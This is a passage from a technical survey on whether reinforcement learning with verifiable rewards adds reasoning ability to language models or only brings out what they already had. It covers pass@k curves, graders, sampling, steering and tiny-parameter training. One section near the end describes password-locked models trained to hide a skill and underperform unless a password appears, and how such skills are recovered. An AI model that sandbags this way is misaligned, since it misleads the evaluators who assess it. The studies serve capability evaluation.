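These experiments count a problem as solved when the final answer is right, and a model can be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that ignored the question and picked one of these at random would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries with probability

1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.64

Yue and colleagues made 1,024 attempts per problem for their AIME 2024 curves. With that many attempts, the random guesser would "solve" about 19 of the 30 problems, as many as their trained 7B model solved and only four fewer than the base model.

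Most of a language model's attempts follow some line of reasoning, and its wrong answers tend to cluster on a few values, so the 64% doesn't measure how many of the successes were luck. But lucky guesses still help the base model more, because a model whose answers are scattered over many values has more chances to hit the right one than a model that keeps repeating the same wrong answer. Guessing could therefore make the curves cross even if the base model's reasoning were no better on any problem. Memorized answers from leaked questions would also count as successes.

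Lucky guesses inflate pass@k more when there are fewer possible answers. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) used a set of probability questions whose answers took only 30 different values. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting model for their training, reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 attempts. They propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Cover@0.2, for example, counts only problems that the model solves on at least one-fifth of its attempts.

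The two measures have an exact relationship:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ

At k = 1, every value of τ has the same weight. As k grows, nearly all the weight moves to values close to zero, so pass@k at large k mostly measures whether a model ever succeeds rather than how often.

On a harder version of the probability questions, the starting model had higher coverage than the trained ones when τ was below 0.01, but its coverage had dropped sharply by τ = 0.025. Across five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, the starting model solved 14.9% of problems in at least one-fifth of its attempts and 1.1% in at least four-fifths. After training with GRPO, the figures were 22.7% and 12.0%. Cover@τ is a good measure of reliability, but it can't distinguish luck from rare ability. A model that reasons its way to the answer once in a hundred attempts fails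 at τ = 0.2, and so does a model that is only guessing.

Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes to check for lucky guesses. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its tries, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer came with correct reasoning. The trained model also solved 25 problems this rarely, and 23 of them had at least one correct answer with correct reasoning.

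For AIME 2024, the researchers first removed 12 problems that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning. The curves looked much the same on the remaining 18. Among the hardest problems the base model had solved, five of six had at least one sound solution. A seventh was too unclear to judge. For the trained model, the count was four of six.

One solution printed by Yue and colleagues shows how hard it is to decide what counts as sound reasoning. In this AIME problem, the model has to find how many of 900 residents own all four of the listed items. Qwen2.5-7B first arrives at a negative number of residents, notices the mistake and starts again. On its last try it uses the right method but writes 1,924 where the sum is 2,024, and 805 where it is 905. Both numbers are 100 too low, and the model subtracts one from the other, so the errors cancel and it reaches the correct answer,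 73. Yue and colleagues present this as a correct chain of thought, but a strict marker would fail the arithmetic.

Lucky guesses are less likely to affect their programming results, because a program has to pass every test in a set and a random guess almost never will. The curves crossed there too, so lucky answers can't explain every crossover.

In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a way to look for guesses automatically. They cut a correct response off at different points, had the model finish it 128 times from each point, and recorded how often the answer was right. When the reasoning helps, this success rate rises as more of the response is kept. If it stays near zero until the end and then jumps, the model probably guessed.

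On AIME 2024, such late jumps appeared in 20% of the correct responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B and 14% of those from Qwen2.5-7B, but in none from Qwen3-32B. Discarding the suspicious responses lowered the pass@k of both Qwen2.5 models on AIME 2025. A late jump can also come from a final calculation that the model often gets wrong, so the method may flag some soundly reasoned solutions. Still, these results suggest that lucky answers inflate pass@k most for small, older models, which include many of the base models in this debate.

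### Marking the reasoning as well as the answer

A team led from Microsoft Research Asia thinks that lucky answers explain the crossover. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. If d of the n attempts meet both conditions, then

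CoT-Pass@k = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose a base model makes 1,024 attempts at a problem and gets the right answer five times, always through faulty reasoning. Its pass@1024 on that problem is 1, but its CoT-Pass@1024 is 0.

Reading so many solutions by hand would take far too long, so Wen and colleagues used another language model, an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, to check each chain several times. They calculated the results separately for chains that passed at least one check, most checks or all of them. They also read some of the verdicts on the hardest problems.

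Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with the trained model DAPO-Qwen-32B, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up or moved ahead, as Yue and colleagues had found. With CoT-Pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because those problems are newer than the base model. The difference was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, another competition set, where the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest this was because the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers, while many Minerva problems are physics or have answers in other forms.

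They also explain why rewarding right answers should improve reasoning. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. Suppose a fifth of the attempts use sound reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the rest use faulty reasoning, which does so 10% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.26. Sound attempts score 0.64 above it on average and faulty ones 0.16 below, so training makes sound reasoning more common even though nobody checks the reasoning. The argument is convincing as long as sound reasoning leads to more right answers. But it describes a model that already reasons soundly on some attempts and learns to do so more often, which is elicitation. Only the AIME curves bear on whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model couldn't solve with more tries, and those curves depend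 on the judge.

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested the judge by giving it solutions with known errors. They started from 720 correct solutions by Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, taken from competition and school-exam problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. A program then made four damaged copies of each. Besides the judge that Wen and colleagues had used, they tested two larger ones. The table shows how often each judge accepted the reasoning, in per cent:

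| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Wen and colleagues' judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number changed in the middle, final answer still right | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Only the final answer changed | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Right answer replaced by the same wrong one throughout | 25 | 54 | 62 |

The fourth kind of damage, deleting the last quarter of the reasoning and putting the right answer back at the end, lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 points.

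For CoT-Pass@k, solutions with damaged reasoning and a right answer matter most, because the answer key already removes those with wrong answers. The judges accepted a solution with a changed number in the middle about as often as an undamaged one. The two larger judges mostly seemed to check whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer. They accepted solutions more often when the wrong answer appeared throughout, even though those solutions contained more errors.

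Taşaltı and colleagues then measured how much the judge affects the scores, using Qwen3.6-35B as the judge for every model. With 64 attempts, pass@k exceeded CoT-Pass@k by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models, but by only 4.1 points for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. The judge approved 61.6% of the older models' correct answers and 94.8% of the newer models'. For current models, CoT-Pass@k therefore adds little to ordinary pass@k.

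This weakens the reply to Yue and colleagues but doesn't refute it. Wen and colleagues used a Qwen2.5 model, and for that family the judges reject many right answers. One changed number in an otherwise polished solution is a mild error, and Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand how far each change affected the later steps. A judge that misses such an error might still detect when a base model gives an answer without any argument. But the judges also barely responded when a quarter of the reasoning was missing, so we can't be confident about what they were rejecting in the older models. For a claim about a small model, it would be better to have people read the base model's rare correct solutions to the hardest problems, as Yue and colleagues did, but to read many more than they did.

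### Which crossovers are real

Both sides of this argument assume that the curves really cross. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, points out that an apparent crossing can be due to chance. Evaluators calculate pass@100 and pass@101 from the same attempts at the same problems, so a base model that is ahead by chance at one value will usually be ahead at the next. The base model may therefore lead over a long stretch of the curve because of luck on a few problems.

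Yang drew an error band around the whole curve of differences and counted a crossover only if the trained model was clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at some larger k. The re-test covered the four SimpleRL-Zoo pairs that Yue and colleagues had used, with 1,000 problems and 128 attempts at each. All four curves crossed, but only the Qwen2.5-7B pair met this standard. It did so narrowly, and no longer did after a correction for testing many pairs.

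The other three crossovers may still be real, because Yang used different problems from Yue and colleagues and a shorter token limit. Yang also calculated that some small crossovers would take thousands of problems to confirm. By that standard, a crossover on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 is very weak evidence by itself.

The token limit can change the verdict too. Yang compared DeepScaleR with its starting model, R1-Distill-1.5B, on the same 1,000 problems under three limits:

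| Token limit | Starting model's attempts cut off | DeepScaleR's attempts cut off | DeepScaleR's lead at k = 1 | Its lead at the largest k tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | 0.5 points (k = 64) |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | −1.1 points (k = 256) |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | −1.5 points (k = 64) |

With the shortest limit, the starting model often ran out of tokens, which hid the crossover and more than doubled DeepScaleR's lead on the first attempt. Only the crossover at 32,000 tokens met Yang's standard. A short limit can also put trained models at a disadvantage. On programming problems with a limit of 2,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and another trained model fell behind the starting model at every k, because the limit cut off more of their attempts than the starting model's.

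For a cleaner test, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems, removed any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training set, and allowed about 32,000 tokens. Two 1.5B models fell behind their starting models as k rose. DeepScaleR went from 7.6 points ahead at k = 1 to 2.0 behind at k = 128, and ProRL, which had more RLVR training, went from 11.4 ahead to 2.1 behind. Two 7B models did not reliably fall behind. At k = 128, AceReason was still 0.8 points ahead and Skywork-OR1 was almost exactly level.

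*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) also reports mixed results. On AIME, the curves crossed for a 7B model but never for a 32B one, and on a type of logic puzzle both trained models went beyond their base models. Crossovers evidently depend on the model, the task and the training, so RLVR doesn't necessarily produce one.

Yang also compared models over many more attempts, 4,096 at each of 3,000 new problems. All the models came from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout, much like the distilled model that Yue and colleagues tested.

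### Reach, reliability and lost diversity

The reweighting formula for ideal reinforcement learning predicts no crossover. When only correct answers earn a reward, ideal training multiplies the odds of success on every problem by the same factor, so pass@k rises at every k. Real crossovers must come from training that departs from this ideal.

A model uses the same parameters for every problem, so strengthening one method on some problems can weaken other methods on the rest. Suppose method A solves 80 problems out of 100, method B solves the other 20, and the base model tries A on 90% of its attempts and B on 10%. Its pass@1 is 74.0% and its pass@32 is 99.3%. Method A earns more rewards because it works on more problems, so training might shift the split to 99% and 1%. Pass@1 then rises to 79.4%, while pass@32 falls to 85.5% because the model rarely tries B. The model can still use B and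 would solve practically every problem within 1,000 attempts, so the crossover in this example shows that it lost diversity rather than ability.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves a general version of this. If each method is the only one that works on some problems, any training that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. If the hardest problems also depend on methods with below-average success, the base model is certain to overtake the trained model at large k. Neither condition always holds. For example, if one method is at least as good as the others on every problem, a model can switch to it without lowering its success rate on any problem.

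Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't extend the range of problems a model can solve and can only make the model more reliable by narrowing that range. But the proof assumes that the model has a fixed list of methods and that training changes only how often it uses each one. The proof therefore doesn't show whether training ever adds a method, which is the point in dispute.

Training can also miss rare successes. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes how a model may settle on a wrong approach before it samples a correct one. If this happens, training should mainly reduce the model's ability to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Training has plenty of successes to reward on problems the base model solves often, and there is no ability to lose on problems it never solves.

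Yang's results show that training can have uneven effects. The starting model for ProRL solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. On average, training made hard problems easier, but the trained models failed every attempt at 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting models had solved. These problems accounted for the whole loss at large k.

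On those problems, the trained models nearly always finished their reasoning and gave the same wrong answer, which was often also the starting model's most common mistake. Yang then gave the trained models up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from. They solved some of the problems this way but not most, so "lost diversity" understates their failure on the rest.

A well-measured crossover therefore shows that training made a model more reliable on its first attempt and that the base model solves more problems within k attempts. It doesn't show that the base model can solve every problem the trained model can. Suppose the base model solves 80 problems out of 100 and the trained model solves 75. Five of those 75 could be problems the base model never solves, but the curves would look the same either way. To check for such problems, an evaluator has to compare the models problem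 by problem, as Du and colleagues did with their 29 problems.

Even then, it is hard to prove that a base model can't solve a problem. If it fails all 1,024 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Qu's experiment with digit strings showed that training can build on successes much rarer than that. The absence of a crossover also doesn't prove that the trained model would stay ahead, because the base model might overtake it at a larger k than anyone has tried.

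Pass@k also assumes that somebody can recognize the correct attempt. The base model in the long training run had a pass@256 of 67.2% on the training problems, but a user without an answer key would have no sure way to pick the right answer out of 256. In programming, the user could run the code against tests and keep whatever passed. In mathematics, RLVR helps partly by removing the need to choose, which is useful even if the model can't solve any new problems.

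The experiment would take fairly little compute for VibeThinker-3B. An evaluator could run its base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, 1,024 times on each of the 30 AIME26 problems, with enough tokens to finish, and read the reasoning behind every correct answer to a problem that it rarely solves. If the base model produced sound solutions to nearly all the problems that VibeThinker-3B solves, the headline result would mostly reflect a gain in reliability. If it produced no sound solutions to many of them, the evaluator would first check whether the skill came from the teachers' worked examples.

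## How little help does it take to bring the capability out?

Pass@k shows what a base model can solve with many tries. Another way to look for a capability the model already has is to see how little help it needs to use it. If a tiny change lets the model solve problems it usually failed, the change can't have supplied much of the skill, so most of the skill was probably there already. Similarly, a student who fails a mathematics paper, then passes after a teacher says "show your working", didn't learn algebra from that advice.

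Researchers often report the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (score with help − base score) / (trained score − base score)

If the base model scores 40, the trained model scores 80, and the base model with help scores 70, the help recovers 75% of the gain. This percentage is informative only if the base model was tested fairly and the help was small.

### Changing only the sampling

The lightest kind of help changes how responses are sampled but not the model or the prompt. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) asked whether RLVR does more than make a model favour responses that were already likely, and they tried to get the same effect without training. Their method, power sampling, is designed to draw responses in proportion to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the base model's probability of producing the whole response x. They used α = 4, so a response that was twice as likely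 as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature does something similar one token at a time, but the results can differ. Suppose a model starts with step A 40% of the time and then always finishes the same way. Otherwise it starts with step B and splits evenly among three endings, so each of those responses has a probability of 0.2. Raising only the first-step probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them gives A a probability of 0.4⁴/(0.4⁴ + 0.6⁴), or about 16%. Doing the same to the probabilities of whole responses, as power sampling does, gives it 0.4⁴/(0.4⁴ + 3 × 0.2⁴), or about 84%. Power sampling therefore avoids first steps that are likely but lead only to responses that are each unlikely.

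Nobody can list every possible response, so Karan and Du use an approximation. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, goes back to a random point and rewrites everything after it. A rule that favours more probable text then decides which version to keep. The model does this ten times before it starts the next block. These are the scores on MATH-500, in per cent:

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After RLVR |
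|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling recovers 87% of the gain from training. But lowering the temperature, an ordinary sampling setting, recovers 67% by itself. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from testing the base model under a poor setting. RLVR barely improved Phi-3.5-mini on this test, so the fact that power sampling beat RLVR there isn't very meaningful. Power sampling also uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

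The method helped much less in a later test with a better baseline. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran it on Qwen3-4B-Base and compared it with sampling at a temperature of 0.6. On MATH-500 it raised the score from 71.1 to 73.5, while RLVR raised it to 84.4. On AIME problems it brought no consistent gain, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Favouring likely responses seems to help mainly on problems where those responses are already good.

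### Fixing the first two tokens

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, chose the first two tokens of each response and let the base model write the rest. To find a good opening, they listed 20 that the model was likely to produce anyway. They had the model answer 30 training problems 16 times each with every opening, and kept the opening that made its answers agree most often, without using the correct answers.

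For Olmo-3-7B, the chosen opening was a full stop and two line breaks, followed by "Okay". It raised the model's MATH-500 score from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with RLVR. For Qwen3-14B, "Alright" and a comma raised the score from 72% to 87%, about the same as RLVR.

Olmo's responses also got longer, from an average of 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but this doesn't explain the gain. The opening still helped when the researchers cut off all responses at the same length. Some other openings led to responses about twice as long but lower scores than with no fixed opening.

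RLVR had made the same openings more common, raising the probability of Olmo's from 14% to 65%. After the first two positions, the base and trained models' next-token predictions mostly matched when both were given the same preceding text.

"Okay" probably works because of the data used late in Olmo's general training. That data included synthetic reasoning traces, which are long chains of thought generated by a model, and 83% of these traces began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data and retraining the model from an earlier checkpoint. Starting a response with "Chicken" gave a score of 2.4% with the original data and 37.2% with the edited data. The opening apparently indicates what kind of text should follow.

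The experiment also makes it less clear what counts as a base model. Olmo's base model could reason at length before RLVR, but it had already trained on long reasoning written by a model. If a developer moves such text from post-training into general training, the base model will already have the skill, even though a teacher model supplied it. Light elicitation can show that the last stage of training added little, but not where the skill came from.

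### Borrowing decisions from the trained model

A good opening helps less on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. RLVR raised the model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. Starting the base model's responses with "Alright" raised it from 10.0% to 13.2%, about 35% of the gain from RLVR.

They then ran the base and trained models side by side. When the two models' top choices for the next token differed, the researchers used the trained model's choice. Otherwise, the base model sampled the token. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and the score rose to 18.4%, a recovery rate of 90.5%. As a control, they kept the same opening but used the base model's top choice wherever the two models disagreed. The score was only 14.7%, so the benefit came mostly from the trained model's choices.

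In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also found that base models and their RLVR-trained versions mostly agree. They fed 50 solutions by an RLVR-trained 32B model to its base model, one token at a time, and the base model's top choice matched about 95% of the tokens. The mismatches were mainly where the trained model checked its work, backtracked or tried another approach.

But 4% is more help than it sounds. The responses in Zhang and colleagues' experiment averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model chose about 250 tokens in each one. It chose them after processing the problem and the work so far, so it could have been guiding the base model through a solution that only the trained model could find. The 90.5% is therefore weaker evidence about the base model than the 35% from a single fixed word.

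Another experiment by Ouyang and colleagues partly answers this objection. They calculated how RLVR had changed a small model's preferences for each next token, then added the same changes to a larger base model's preferences. With changes from a 14B model, a 32B base model's MATH-500 score rose from 68.6 to 80.7, compared with 78.2 for the trained 14B model and 81.3 for the 32B model after its own RLVR. On AIME 2024, the 32B base model's score rose from 3.3 to 18.3, compared with 14.4 and 27.6 respectively. The combination beat the trained 14B model on both tests, so the 32B base model must have contributed some ability of its own.

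### Steering the base model's reasoning

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate knowing how to do a reasoning step from knowing when to do it. They sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning by function into 5 to 15 kinds. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's hidden states that made the model more likely to write that kind of sentence.

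The base model then wrote solutions with help from these directions. Where the two models disagreed about the next token, the trained model's hidden state determined which direction to use. The researchers tested nine pairs of base and trained models. These are some of their MATH-500 scores, in per cent:

| Base model | How the trained model was made | Base | Steered | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
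| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 |

Across three benchmarks, steering recovered an average of 76% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distillation, but their results average 11% only if they include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. The four purely distilled pairs average about 8%.

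The controls suggest that the directions carried real information. For two of the reinforcement learning pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gain. Choosing the kind of step at random cut this to 20–28%, and replacing the directions with random ones made the models perform worse than they did with no help.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation adds new ones. The claim about reinforcement learning has better support, because low recovery after distillation could also mean that their method failed to find the right directions, as they acknowledge. Even so, VibeThinker-3B was trained with distillation and then RLVR, as was QwQ-32B, for which steering recovered only about 20%.

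### Training 13 numbers

Training can also be a very light form of help if it changes almost nothing. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, froze all 7.6 billion parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used RLVR to adjust just 13 added numbers. Each matrix of parameters W in the network became

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V are computed from W and represent its two strongest directions. The matrices P are random and never change. Training adjusts only the numbers v, which many weight matrices share, so changing one number shifts a large part of the network in a way fixed before training.

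The headline result is a score of 91% on GSM8K. The abstract calls the model "8B", although the experiments used the 7B version. A bigger problem is that the untrained model's score differs between experiments. In the experiment behind the headline, it scored 76%, which makes the gain 15 points. In a second experiment, where the training problems came from a harder set, the same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K and the version with 13 trained numbers scored 91.8%, a gain of less than four points. The two experiments had different set-ups, so much of the headline gain may come from a weak baseline.

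Harder benchmarks are more informative. In the second experiment, training 13 numbers raised the MATH-500 score from 64.6 to 74.6, compared with 78.2 for training every parameter. On AIME 2024, the score rose from 3.3 to 16.0, compared with 20.0 for full training. Across six benchmarks, training the 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the gain from full training. Morris and colleagues took the untrained and fully trained scores from another team's report, so differences in testing could affect these figures too.

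Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training changed only its style, perhaps by making it write longer solutions. This would be consistent with the experiments in which random rewards improved Qwen models.

Supervised fine-tuning worked less well with so few numbers. On GSM8K, it reached 83% with 13 numbers, compared with 91% for RLVR, and it needed 100 to 1,000 times as many numbers to do equally well. Morris and colleagues attribute this to the many details in a worked example that the model has to learn even though they don't affect whether the answer is right. A reward indicates only whether an attempt succeeded, which takes one bit.

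### What fits in 208 bits

The 13 numbers take up 16 bits each, or 26 bytes in total, the size of 26 letters of plain text. During the GSM8K training, the model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three rounds, so it received at most 90,000 bits of reward. Whatever it learned from that reward had to fit into 208 bits. Everything else the trained model can do must come from the base model's parameters, since the rest of the added machinery is either random or copied from them.

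How much a message can teach depends on what its reader already knows. You couldn't explain percentages, rates and fractions in 26 letters, or 208 bits, to someone who had never heard of them. But Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers fits into 17 characters of Python, `while b:a,b=b,a%b`, which a computer can follow because it already has a Python interpreter. In principle, 208 bits could add one short method to a network that already had the parts. The small number of bits therefore rules out teaching a broad skill from scratch, but not supplying a missing piece. Qu's experiment with digit strings showed that a model can have all the parts of a skill and still fail every problem.

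The same reasoning applies to the other kinds of help. Choosing one opening out of 20 takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, and using that opening for every problem raised Olmo's score by 36 points. The borrowed tokens require much more information. If their positions in the response were unpredictable, listing those positions would take about 1,500 bits per response, without specifying which tokens to write.

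| Help | Size | Same for every problem? | Did finding it require correct answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed opening (Wang and colleagues) | About 4.3 bits | Yes | No |
| Trained numbers (Morris and colleagues) | 208 bits | Yes | Yes, for training problems |
| Steering (Venhoff and colleagues) | 5 to 15 directions, plus choices made during each response | Only the directions | Yes, for training problems |
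| Borrowed tokens (Zhang and colleagues) | About 250 tokens per response | No | Yes, for training problems |

Help that is fixed in advance can't contain the answers to hundreds of unseen problems, but help that changes from problem to problem might. Even a single bit is enough to give away the answer to a yes-or-no question. Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiment had this problem because the researchers used the answer to each question to choose the hidden states that helped with it. Wang and colleagues' opening avoids the problem completely, which makes it the cleanest evidence here that a base model contained a skill.

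A skill the base model already contains still isn't available on demand. The base model scores 42% for someone who doesn't know about the opening, while the trained model scores 75% for anyone. Small changes can also be hard to find. Setting the 13 numbers in the GSM8K experiment took a full training run, with tens of thousands of attempts. The amount of information in the help is evidence about what the base model contained, but it doesn't measure how easily someone could have brought the skill out.

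### Measuring how much a model learned

The number of trained parameters sets only an upper limit on what a model learned. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure the amount itself. For each of n training examples, the evaluator records how badly the model predicts the answer just before training on it. This loss, ℓᵢ, is in bits and is equal to −log₂ of the probability that the model gives the correct answer. After training, the evaluator measures the average loss on new examples, L_test. The excess description length (EDL) is

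EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L_test

Suppose a model trains on 100 examples and ends with a loss of 0.5 bits on new ones. If its loss is 20 bits on the first example and 0.5 bits on each of the other 99, the EDL is 69.5 − 50 = 19.5 bits. This suggests elicitation, because one example was enough. If the loss instead falls slowly and averages 8 bits over the 100 examples, the EDL is 800 − 50 = 750 bits, which looks more like teaching.

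*Bits That Count* applies this measure to models of several families and sizes. It reports that when a model already has a skill, a few bits from a single example can often bring out much of its best performance. Teaching a new skill to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar pattern in the number of parameters trained. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, while recovering 95% of it took thousands or tens of thousands.

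EDL depends on the training method and the order of the examples, so the same model can get different values. A low value can also occur without elicitation. Training on random labels gives an EDL near zero because there is nothing general to learn, so evaluators also have to check that performance improved. The loss can also drop early in training because the model is learning the answer format rather than the skill.

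### Why results from large models may not apply to small ones

Light help works less well on smaller models. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 29 reasoning traces written by DeepSeek R1. The 32B model recovered substantial reasoning performance, while the 1.5B and 7B models improved slightly or got worse. The smaller models did get better at predicting traces they hadn't seen, so they were apparently learning to write like R1 without solving more problems.

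The 32B model also improved substantially when training changed only 0.03% as many parameters, so having more parameters to adjust can't alone explain its advantage. It more likely already contained more of the skill.

Morris and colleagues found a similar difference between two smaller models. Training 13 numbers in the 7B model recovered about 66% of the average gain on six benchmarks, but training 16 numbers in a 3B model recovered only 29%. The 3B model needed 252 numbers to reach 80%. Those numbers still hold only about 4,000 bits, so the 3B model also seems to have already contained much of what RLVR brought out.

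Steering gives the best evidence that even very small models contain useful reasoning steps. It recovered 95% of the gain from reinforcement learning for a 0.5B model and 81% for a 1.5B model, averaged over three benchmarks. But reinforcement learning had achieved much less with these models. The 0.5B model reached only 36.6% on MATH-500, compared with 95.8% for the 32B model. For the two smallest distilled pairs, at 1.5B and 8B, steering recovered essentially nothing.

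These results suggest that small models already have the modest skills that reinforcement learning brings out in them, but little of the long, careful reasoning that they can copy from a teacher. An experiment showing that a 32B model "already knew" how to reason is therefore poor evidence about a 3B model. VibeThinker-3B combines a small base model with distillation from long solutions, the combination for which light help has recovered the least. This makes it more plausible that the teachers' solutions added something, though none of these studies tested VibeThinker-3B's base model.

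The model family also matters. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Nearly all the striking results come from Qwen and Olmo models. Olmo's training data is known to include reasoning traces, and Qwen's may have included problems like those in the tests.

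### Calibrating with a skill known to be there

In all these experiments, nobody knows for certain which capabilities the base model already had. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created a test case where the answer is known. They trained models, mostly with 7B parameters, to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to answer like a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the skill without the password, which shows how much help is needed when a skill is definitely present.

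Fine-tuning on a single good worked example was often enough to recover most of the skill on tasks with long answers, such as mathematics and programming. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a full solution. Examples from one subject or level of difficulty usually also restored performance on the others.

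The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on solutions by a weaker model, Llama 7B, did better than Llama but often stayed far below their real ability, however many examples they were given. Reinforcement learning was less reliable than good examples because it needs some successes to reward. It often recovered most of the skill in programming, but did worse in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model that could solve almost none of the problems.

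If one example can restore a hidden skill in a 7B model, the failure of 29 traces to help another 7B model suggests that the second model didn't have the skill in such an easily restored form. The comparison is inexact because Greenblatt and colleagues had first trained their models to be good at the task, which may have made the hidden skill easier to reach than one picked up during general training. In a toy experiment with models of 18 million parameters, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards.

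In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared more kinds of help on password-locked models and found that fine-tuning worked best. Putting solved examples in the prompt and fixing the start of the response worked reasonably well, but steering hidden states was not effective. So when steering recovers little of a distilled model's gain, the skill may be missing, or steering may be the wrong tool. If a small amount of help brings out a skill, that is good evidence the skill was present, but a failure is weak evidence that it was missing until someone has also tried fine-tuning on good examples.

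### Recording the help

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common kinds of elicitation: prompting a model, possibly with supporting software, and fine-tuning it for the particular task. A prompt can give a model as much help as training can. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore count a model as having a capability only if a "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability. Asking a model to translate French like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not.

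A claim that a base model could or couldn't do something should therefore come with a record of the help the model had. For a prompt or a fixed opening, the record should include the exact text, the number of alternatives the evaluators tried, and the problems they used to choose between them. For training, it should include the number and source of the worked examples, the number of parameters trained, and the number of rewarded attempts. It should also show whether the help varied between problems and whether anyone used correct answers to choose it. Hints from a person during a test, which are common in security testing, also count as help.

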